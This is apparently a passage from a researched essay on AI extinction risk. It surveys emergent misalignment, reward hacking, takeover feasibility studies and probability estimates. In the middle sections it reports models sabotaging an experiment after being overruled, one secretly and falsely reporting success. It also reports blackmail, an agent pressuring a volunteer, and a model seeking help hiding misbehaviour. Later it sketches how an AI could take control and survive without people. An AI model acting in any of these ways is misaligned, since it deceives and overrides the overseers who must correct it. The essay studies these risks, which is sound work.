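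The view that AI would harm people as a by-product of using the most efficient means does little to explain why a model gives a stranger dangerous advice in answer to an unrelated question. The advice doesn't help the model complete any task more efficiently. The harm comes from the model's character, and a different character would not cause it in the same conversation.

The character isn't always consistent, however. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model separately on six kinds of bad material, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. It would be a stretch to say that those describing themselves as aligned had a villain's goals. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also cites work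 showing that, after later training on harmless material, a model can pass general tests but still misbehave on prompts that resemble the original bad material.

Reward hacking, where harm is a means to an end, may lead to emergent misalignment, where harm comes from the model's character. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat in realistic training became misaligned more widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists this result among its precursors. The security-course experiment suggests that this might happen because a model that cheats on thousands of tests is repeatedly given evidence that it is the sort of character who cheats.

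If that is right, the two sides of the dispute may be describing different stages of one process. Cheating starts as the easiest way to earn a reward, and training then makes it a trait of the model. The model would then cheat even when cheating no longer earns a reward.

### When a model objects

Some of the newest experiments involve models that act on moral objections. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional AI company that is about to change a model in a way that raises questions about the model's welfare. The agent running the company's experiment has already objected twice, and its managers have overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

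Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of the secret cases, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would notice and start it again, so it made the experiment fail quietly and reported that everything had gone well. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did once. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 runs and told the team what it had done.

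Explaining Gemini's secret sabotage requires both its goals and its choice of means. Its concern for the other model gave it a reason to interfere, and a system without that concern would have run the experiment. It chose secrecy as a means because open resistance looked likely to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have shared the concern but not the willingness to deceive. The example also shows that concern for another mind, an admirable value, can lead a system to oppose the people it works for.

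### Consistent goals or a hot mess?

Both views assume that a dangerous AI will pursue something consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of current models look like that. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is *bias*. If its answers are scattered, its error is *variance*. The two add up:

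error = bias² + variance

The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *incoherence*. It would be low for a model that steadily pursued the wrong goal and high for one that failed in a different way each time.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to be less coherent on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a target. As the networks grew, they learned where the target was faster than they learned to move toward it reliably.

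Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. A scenario by Lynch and colleagues gives this some support. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a founder mislead his investors about a payment he was hiding from them. In another, it disobeyed him and warned them. It is hard to say what goal would explain both actions.

But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more dependable. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from variance, so its incoherence is 40 percent. A larger model has an error of 3, with 1 from bias and 2 from variance. Its incoherence is 67 percent, although it has less variance than the small model as well as less bias. Whether a system can hold to a plan long enough to take over depends on the amount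 of variance, not on its share of the error.

The researchers also note that their tasks had sensible scoring. They expect that when developers train a model on a flawed score, the bias from that flaw will dominate as the model improves and its other errors shrink. Reward hacking comes from such flaws, and it isn't random. Gui found that different models searched for the answers with similar sequences of commands, and turned to more specialized methods as the obvious ones failed. A very capable model might therefore behave erratically on problems that its developers scored well, but consistently pursue one aim on those they scored badly.

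### Are the tests too artificial?

Critics have reason to distrust the blackmail study. A real company would rarely leave an AI alone with evidence of an affair, a threat of shutdown and no acceptable way to object. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". And if Kutasov and colleagues are right that the model blackmails people because the prompt reads like a thriller, we may learn more from the result about how the model responds to thrillers than about how it would behave in a real office.

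These are strong reasons not to treat the blackmail rates as forecasts, but weaker objections to using the experiments to test *why* models misbehave. To test whether models misbehave because honest routes are harder, an experiment has to make those routes harder, and closing them off is one way to do that. The thriller problem is also partly a finding, because a system that slips into a fictional role when events turn dramatic might do the same in a real emergency.

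Models may also realize that they are in a test, but it is hard to say in which direction this skews the results. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. In the welfare scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

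Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues deliberately avoided dramatic scenarios, and found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs. Their low overall rate of shortcuts is probably a better guide to ordinary office work than the blackmail study is. The objection that the model is playing a part applies even less to reward hacking, where the model has a real program to write and a real test to pass.

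A few cases also come from outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published an article attacking a volunteer on a software project, to pressure him into accepting a contribution he had rejected. METR says OpenAI shared incidents from its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

There is a bigger gap between all of these systems and a superintelligence. No experiment has offered a model the chance to gain a galaxy by killing everyone, and what a system would gain or give up is quite different at that scale. In the office tasks, models misbehaved most when they had no honest way to succeed. A very powerful system would have many more honest ways to succeed, which fits Christiano and Greenblatt's suspicion that such systems would do less expedient harm. But it would also have much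 more to gain from breaking a rule, and nobody can use office tasks to measure how much weight it would give to people then.

Better behavior in future tests won't answer this question by itself. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

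## Could AI physically cause human extinction by the means proposed?

Experiments on current models test what an AI would choose to do. Whether it could kill everyone if it chose to is a separate question, and people can answer part of it without knowing the AI's goals.

In a *feasibility analysis*, researchers work out what a proposed means of killing everyone would have to achieve and compare that with known limits, such as the number of weapons in the world. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe could cause extinction only if it killed virtually everybody in every kind of environment where people live, and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

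Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step toward extinction needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI could start a war or bring down the power grid doesn't show that nobody would survive. They treat the collapse of civilization and the permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes from extinction, since both could leave many people alive.

### The RAND study

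RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people might be too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

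They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Vermeer's team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, a pandemic would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thinks engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. The team could neither determine whether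 this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The figure of 800,000 survivors may be too comforting. If the deaths were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor. The RAND team accepts that a small population living among the ruins would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that an attacker could combine several methods.

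The team concluded that ordinary carbon dioxide emissions wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a large enough release could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove its hypothesis, although it was unclear what an AI would contribute. This is more worrying than the article's general message that extinction would be very hard to cause.

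In all three scenarios, the team says, an AI would need

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. But an AI could have the objective that RAND says is necessary, causing extinction, whether its final goal was paperclips or digits of pi, because extinction could be an instrumental goal, as in Soares's argument about rivals. RAND's requirement seems to favor the particular-goals view only if extinction has to be a final goal, since few final goals are about killing everyone.

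### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors win by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom by killing everyone. An AI that had taken control this way could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. The Observatory gives the share as 0.01 percent. More exactly, it is

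1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.000128

or 0.0128 percent, about one person in 7,800. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people.

The arithmetic is roughly right, but the death count is too low. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the invasion, and including them roughly triples the share to 0.04 percent. The Dutch surrendered because a German army was already in the country and German aircraft could bomb Utrecht as they had bombed Rotterdam. An AI would need comparable strength to force a surrender by killing so few people. The Dutch also expected most people to survive the occupation. People who believed that surrender meant extinction would have much less reason to stop fighting, so an AI that planned to kill everyone would have to hide its plan.

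The murders that followed the surrender support the Observatory's point that control makes killing easier. The occupiers and their helpers murdered about 102,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, nearly ninety times the number of people who died in the bombing. But most other people in the country survived, because the Nazis chose their victims according to their ideology and didn't want to kill everyone.

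In the comments on the reply, a reader objects that the Observatory has unfairly changed the question, because RAND deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction. The Observatory answers that an AI with lasting control would be in no hurry and could even order some people to kill others. The reader is right about the study's scope, but RAND examined only the case where people can still resist. Anyone asking whether AI could cause extinction also has to consider the case where an AI already has lasting control.

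AIs might not need to be superintelligent to take control. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could do it if they outnumbered people, had more resources and worked together. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that the systems of the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

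An AI that had already taken control could cause human extinction more easily, but people would pose less of a threat to it, so it would have less reason to kill them.

### Means that nobody has thought of

The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three means that people had already thought of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly notes that hardly anyone could have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. A panel of experts in 1700 could have studied cannon, fire and poisoned wells, concluded that none could kill everyone, and missed the worst threat.

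This is a good reason not to treat RAND's three scenarios as a complete list, but it is weak evidence that a fourth means exists, because the same objection would apply however many means RAND had studied. The reader who complained about goalposts asked for a concrete example and pointed out that even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools. Physics limits what any machine can do, but it allows much that people can't do yet.

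### Who would keep the power on?

RAND's requirement that an AI be able to keep operating without people applies to unknown weapons as well as familiar ones. Yudkowsky has compared losing a conflict with a superintelligence to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies in a blog post that an AI that did this today would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on suppliers all over the world whose engineers learned much of their work on the job.

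An AI could try to learn all these skills first. AI Impacts thinks this would be much easier to notice than a hidden goal, since it is hard to run a chip factory in secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* sets out a similar argument, that people would see an army of ordinary robots and attack it before it was complete.

But people may see the robots and welcome them. Companies already buy robots and would buy better ones. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of a robot economy, the robots start out in 2030 as legal persons, with unions and a promise to give their earnings to charity. An AI could wait for such an economy to develop, then take it over once it no longer needed people.

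The suicide argument also assumes that an AI cares about its long-term future. AI Impacts accepts this, and replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. Even an AI that wants to survive might take the risk if waiting seemed worse. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of rebuilding industry without people, but only a 20 percent chance of surviving if it waits, because it expects people to replace it first. It would then do better to attack now. It might not need to make chips right away. With solar panels, a few robots and a large stock of abandoned computers, it could have several years to work out how to make them.

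An AI might also take over while it still needs people, and make them work for it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, considers this plausible in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She suggests watching for the point at which AI becomes *self-sufficient*, meaning that if every human suddenly died, the AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, build power stations and repair everything that broke. An AI that killed everyone before it reached this point would also destroy itself.

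In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will stop needing humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty years.

Lee points to small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus, and which he wrote would soon be everywhere. Six years later they weren't, perhaps because they still needed people to look after them and earned little money. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. If an AI took as long, its last chips would wear out before the factories were running again. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do this work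 because it is so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to estimate the number carefully and track it as it falls. Once it reached a few thousand, an AI might be able to bribe or coerce enough workers to sustain itself. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because the necessary jobs are scattered around the world. For example, an AI that needs something from a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine.

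### Robots in late 2026

A humanoid robot could in principle do many jobs without changes to the workplace, so Lee treats humanoids as an early warning. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates of shipments in the first half of the year, ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. A Chinese industry report covered in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives a figure of more than 40,000. The research firm Counterpoint counts more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

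Even if each of those 38,000 robots could replace a person, they would make up only 0.2 percent of a workforce of 20 million. But Counterpoint's figure for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, and four or five more years at that rate would bring the total to tens of millions. Few industries grow so fast for so long, and Counterpoint found that most of the recent growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, where robots don't have to do work like repairing power lines.

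The robots' abilities matter more than their number. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behavior.

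This large improvement from better training gives some support to Cotra's view that robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. But even a robot that succeeds 56 percent of the time would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in 330 attempts. Folding a towel badly does no harm, but a mistake with a high-voltage cable might destroy the robot. Lee worries particularly about repairs, since somebody has to replace an elbow motor that wears out every week. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, likewise writes that the industry's next test is whether its robots can work reliably and cheaply enough.

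For now, then, an AI that killed everyone would very probably lose the electricity and chips it runs on. This may change faster than one would expect from the robot figures. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a superintelligence steering the best of today's robots, or coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. In that case, much of the necessary skill could arrive with a single new model. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee accepts that such machines may be possible but thinks they could take decades to develop.

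### What a feasibility analysis can rule out

If there aren't enough nuclear warheads to kill everyone, it doesn't matter how clever the AI is or what it wants. But the number of warheads can change. The world had about 70,000 in the 1980s, and an AI with its own factories could build more. Likewise, an AI that can't survive without tens of millions of workers today may be able to survive without them in ten years. A feasibility analysis can rule out a means only at a given level of technology, so it needs repeating as the technology changes.

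The method can also show that a by-product would be deadly. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which is tiny compared with the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. If an AI's industry released much more heat, the Earth would warm until it radiated the extra energy into space. With P for the extra heat and S for the absorbed sunlight, the warming in degrees Celsius is roughly

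255 × ((1 + P/S)^(1/4) − 1)

where 255 is the temperature in kelvins at which the Earth now radiates its heat away. An economy that used 4,000 times as much energy as people do today would warm the planet by about 35 degrees, to an average of 50°C. At 16,000 times, the average would be above the boiling point of water. That is only fourteen doublings. Human energy use, growing at 2 percent a year, would need almost five centuries to get there, but an AI economy that doubled every year would need fourteen years.

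This rough estimate leaves out the extra water vapor in a hotter atmosphere, which would trap more heat. It also assumes that the energy comes from fusion or from collectors in space, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports an argument that the Earth doesn't have enough energy for a runaway AI, and that a system which ruined its surroundings would destroy itself. Energy from space would solve the shortage. The second point has some merit, since computers need cooling too, and an AI might move its industry off the planet before the oceans boiled. But chips work at temperatures that would kill people and crops.

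An AI wouldn't need to aim to cause extinction to overheat the Earth in this way, and after a takeover it wouldn't need to hide what it was doing. RAND's conclusion that extinction couldn't be an accident is limited to its three scenarios. For the climate scenario, RAND's team reasoned that a release on that scale couldn't be unintentional because the AI would have to conceal it from human observers. That reasoning no longer holds once the observers can't intervene.

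After a takeover, it is therefore physically possible for an AI to cause human extinction as a by-product, but not inevitable. The AI could accept a short delay to keep people alive, and we can't tell from calculations about heat or warheads whether it would.

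## How are probabilities put on the different routes to harm?

Nobody can calculate whether an AI in control of the world would wait a month to keep people alive, so estimates of how many people would die depend on judgment. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives the most detailed estimate by route, though he calls it low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All his figures are conditional on misaligned AIs having already taken over, so they don't include the probability of a takeover.

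### Three routes to extinction

Greenblatt considers three ways in which people might die. They roughly match by-product, goal-driven and expedient harm.

| Route | Kind of harm | Chance that everyone dies | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | By-product | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| Active wish to kill or remake people | Goal-driven | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
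| The takeover itself | Expedient | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The figures for wider harm include the cases where everyone dies. The figures for the takeover itself apply only to futures where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25 percent, close to the simple sum of 24. If the routes are independent, everyone dies unless all three fail to cause extinction, which gives

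1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22

or about 22 percent. The total would be about 23 percent if the routes never overlapped, and 19 percent if an AI that wanted people dead always belonged to the group whose industry would have killed them anyway. For guesses as rough as these, the differences hardly matter.

Greenblatt also estimates that about half of all people would die on average. In the 75 percent of futures without extinction, he expects 35 percent of people to die, so the overall share is

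0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't show how he got the 35 percent, but his other figures give roughly the same result. In futures without extinction, they imply that expansion kills about 16 percent of people and the takeover about 21 percent. If active ill will adds 3 percent, the share who die is 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 36 percent.

An average death toll of half of humanity could come from equal chances that nobody dies and that everybody dies, so it doesn't mean that about half would probably survive. Levin expects an outcome near one of those extremes.

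### What the by-product figure measures

The 15 percent for industrial expansion depends mostly on how likely the AI is to have some motive for keeping people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85 percent. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs or never gets around to acting on it. That would leave people protected in

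0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly 70 percent of futures. But he also sees a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, with a weight of more than one in a thousand, and so lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 percent. Protection then succeeds in 72 percent of futures and fails in 28. He brings the 28 down to 25 because some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all.

Expansion is the largest of the three routes to extinction, but an AI's particular goals still matter. In this model, expansion kills large numbers of people only if the AI has no motive to spare them or its motive is too weak. If every AI had a strong enough motive, the 15 percent would fall to zero, although the quickest way to build factories would be just as deadly as before.

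The 15 percent therefore largely reflects how often Greenblatt expects protective motives to be missing. It also depends on his view that sparing people would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources. If sparing them took a tenth, small motives would almost never be enough. The figure can't be divided into a part due to means and a part due to goals, because the effect of each depends on the other.

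### If protective motives are unlikely

The reader of the Redwood Research post who imagined an AI weighing human lives against stars accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Besides his 1 percent for preferences learned in training, he gives 1 percent to a deal with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 percent to deals with aliens. (These add up to only 7 to 12 percent.)

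How much this changes the total depends on how often expansion kills everyone when nothing holds it back. Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AI has no protective motive at all, and his 15 percent for extinction from expansion happens to equal his 15 percent chance of that. If the two figures really go together, the critic's estimate raises extinction from expansion to between 85 and 90 percent. With the other routes unchanged, the total becomes

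1 − 0.15 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

at the lower end and 91 percent at the upper end.

A less drastic way to rework the model keeps Greenblatt's ratio, in which 15 of every 25 disasters from expansion kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then just over 50 percent. Either method at least doubles Greenblatt's total of 22 percent, whereas doubling the probabilities of both other routes would raise it only to 30 percent.

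The 85 percent itself combines two quite different hopes. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would care enough about people for their own sake at about 35 percent. By "enough" he meant that it would spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive. He put the chance that trade would give it a reason to do so at about 75 percent. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be

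1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

which is almost exactly his original figure.

The trade would be with aliens or other powerful beings who want humanity to survive and would reward an AI for sparing it. Some might be too far away for the AI ever to contact. In *acausal trade*, each side works out what the other wants and how it would reason, and acts on that without exchanging messages. For example, an AI might spare people in the hope that distant beings who reason in a similar way will do something it values.

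The 75 percent applies only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers it more for a different outcome. Greenblatt also accepts that the two hopes are linked, because both become less likely if kindness toward weaker creatures is rare. Much of his optimism depends on trade with beings that nobody has observed. If that trade fails altogether and only the 35 percent remains, the harsher of the two methods puts extinction at about 68 percent.

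One commenter in that discussion gives both hopes lower odds. He gives trade at most a 50 percent chance of saving people from something like death, and says only doubt about his own reasoning keeps him from putting it below 1 percent. He gives kindness at most about 25 percent. He argues that some buyers might prefer an unchanging frozen copy of humanity or a pleasant zoo. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people nearly as bad as killing them.

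Others object that an AI with a faint liking for people might never give them any resources, just as someone who likes apples but much prefers peaches may only ever buy peaches. Greenblatt answers that an AI doesn't slightly care about people, in his sense, if it would always rather use a spare galaxy for something else. That makes the 85 percent figure harder to defend, because the AI then needs a particular kind of preference and not just any faint liking for people.

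### Other estimates and how they get mixed up

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano writes that billions of deaths after a takeover are "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". This is the probability that billions die, while Greenblatt estimates the share of all people who would die, which he also puts at half. If "billions" meant four billion deaths, Christiano's figure would imply that a quarter of all people die on average.

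Christiano ranks his routes without giving them numbers, putting conflict between AI systems first and pure indifference last. Greenblatt considers industrial expansion the most likely route. But Greenblatt counts impatience and races between AIs as reasons why expansion might kill people, whereas Christiano lists them separately, so they may disagree more about how to classify the harm than about what would happen.

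*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces Christiano's guesses about the overall risk. He gives a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of one, so he expects about half of takeovers to kill most humans. He also gives a 20 percent chance that most humans die from any cause within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. The other 9 percentage points come from other causes, such as more destructive wars.

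Lists of famous people's estimates, read alone, would give a different impression. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Christiano at 50 percent for human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has him at 46 percent. The 46 percent is his estimate that humanity will somehow have irreversibly ruined its future, whether or not anyone dies. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes this estimate correctly but gives it as 55 percent. Christiano's estimate that a takeover kills most people is about a quarter of the figure in either list.

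The lists differ on other people too. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is at 50 percent in one and at 10 to 20 percent in the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, but in the interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization. He included harm from people, organizations and nations as well as from the AI itself. None of these figures shows whether someone leans toward the cheapest-means view or the particular-goals view.

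Even a careful person's estimates change, and the changes in Greenblatt's give a fair idea of how precise these figures are. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover kills more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it then kills everyone, which made extinction 33 percent likely. He later edited the first figure to 20 percent, which capped the chance of extinction at 20 percent. His post for Redwood Research put extinction at 25 percent. More recently, he raised the chance that expansion kills most people to about 35 percent.

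### Multiplying the steps

Greenblatt adds up alternative ways for people to die. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies the steps of a single argument. He asks how likely it is that all six of these claims will be true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
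2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

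Carlsmith gives each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities. His result was about 5 percent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

A doubling sounds like a major change of mind, but it takes surprisingly little. If all six claims had the same probability, 61 percent each would give

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05

and 69 percent each would give 0.11. Few people could say whether they think a claim like the third is 61 or 69 percent likely.

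Carlsmith's breakdown ends with people losing power and doesn't cover how many would die or why. He mentions that an AI could gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods, or by destroying people who stood in its way. His figure therefore includes all three kinds of harm, as well as futures where everyone lives comfortably under AI rule.

### Errors in judging scenarios

People who multiply steps often treat linked claims as independent. Suppose that controlling AI turns out to be either hard or easy, with equal chances. If it is hard, each of three later steps toward disaster has an 80 percent chance. If it is easy, each has a 20 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true would give each step 50 percent, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is

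0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26

or more than twice as much. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the next step becomes more likely. Carlsmith's method allows for this because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier claims came true. The difficulty is to imagine that fully. A person who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may still picture today's fairly safe world when estimating the fifth step.

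A long list of developments that could each prevent disaster can also push the estimate down. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* works through 11 claims, starting with a 15 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at all significant cognitive tasks won't arrive by 2040. If any one of 11 independent developments could prevent disaster, each would need only about a 28 percent chance to bring the risk down to 2.76 percent. But such developments are rarely independent. A discovery that made AI easier to build might make it arrive sooner and leave less time to make it safe. The 11 inputs are also too uncertain to justify giving the result to two decimal places.

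Another error is to leave routes out. Carlsmith says he examines one specific worry among many, so his 5 percent is not an estimate of all the danger from AI. Greenblatt's three routes are broader but exclude deaths from wars between humans over AI that end without a takeover. RAND's three scenarios have similar gaps.

Vivid detail misleads people in the opposite direction, by making a story feel more likely. A story in which an AI hires a laboratory, releases a virus and kills everyone to stop a rival from being built can't be more likely than the bare statement that an AI kills everyone, because every future that fits the story also fits the statement. If extinction follows a quarter of takeovers, a third of those extinctions involve a virus and half of those are meant to prevent a rival, the detailed story has about a 4 percent chance after a takeover. Detail is still useful for finding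 out whether a route would work.

Detail can also inflate a total when people judge many dangers separately. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered and then revise their estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and had exactly a 10 percent chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

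1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85 percent within five years. Perhaps the experts believe that, since a catastrophe could mean a financial loss of $100 billion without a single death. But the risks also overlap. A cyberattack by an AI with dangerous abilities could count under more than one heading, so nobody should add the answers together.

### What the past suggests

One way to avoid being carried away by a story is to start from a *reference class*, a group of past events that resemble the one in question. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several such groups and worked out how often their members led to something like extinction. These are three of his results for a period of fifty years:

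| What superhuman AI is compared with | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| A new, much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| An invention that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Both averages give more weight to the comparisons he finds more credible, but the geometric average is less sensitive to a few high figures. For a new species, the choice of average alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than ten.

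The figures for inventions show how much depends on the starting assumption. Human extinction has never happened, so a simple count would put its chance at zero. Freitas-Groff instead begins as if there had already been half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions that people survived, the estimated chance that the next one kills everyone is

0.5 / (n + 1)

This is 6.25 percent with 7 such inventions and 0.6 percent with 81. His own results have nearly the same range, and he admits that deciding which inventions seemed threatening is subjective. The record is also biased, because no one would have survived to count an invention that killed everyone.

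His methods put the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He also estimates that superhuman AI would come to control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources now available to people. The two estimates support treating loss of control and extinction as separate questions, although they aren't directly comparable because the second is a share of resources, not a probability.

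A common objection, which critics call "reference-class tennis", is that each side will pick the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low figure depends on. That is useful because much of the dispute is over which comparison to choose. Someone who compares AI with a new species will expect a creature that evolved its own goals and will take what it needs, while someone who compares it with a faulty car will expect a product that its makers mostly got right. Counting mammal extinctions can't settle the matter for a person who isn't sure which kind of thing an AI will be.

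### Asking experts, forecasters and machines

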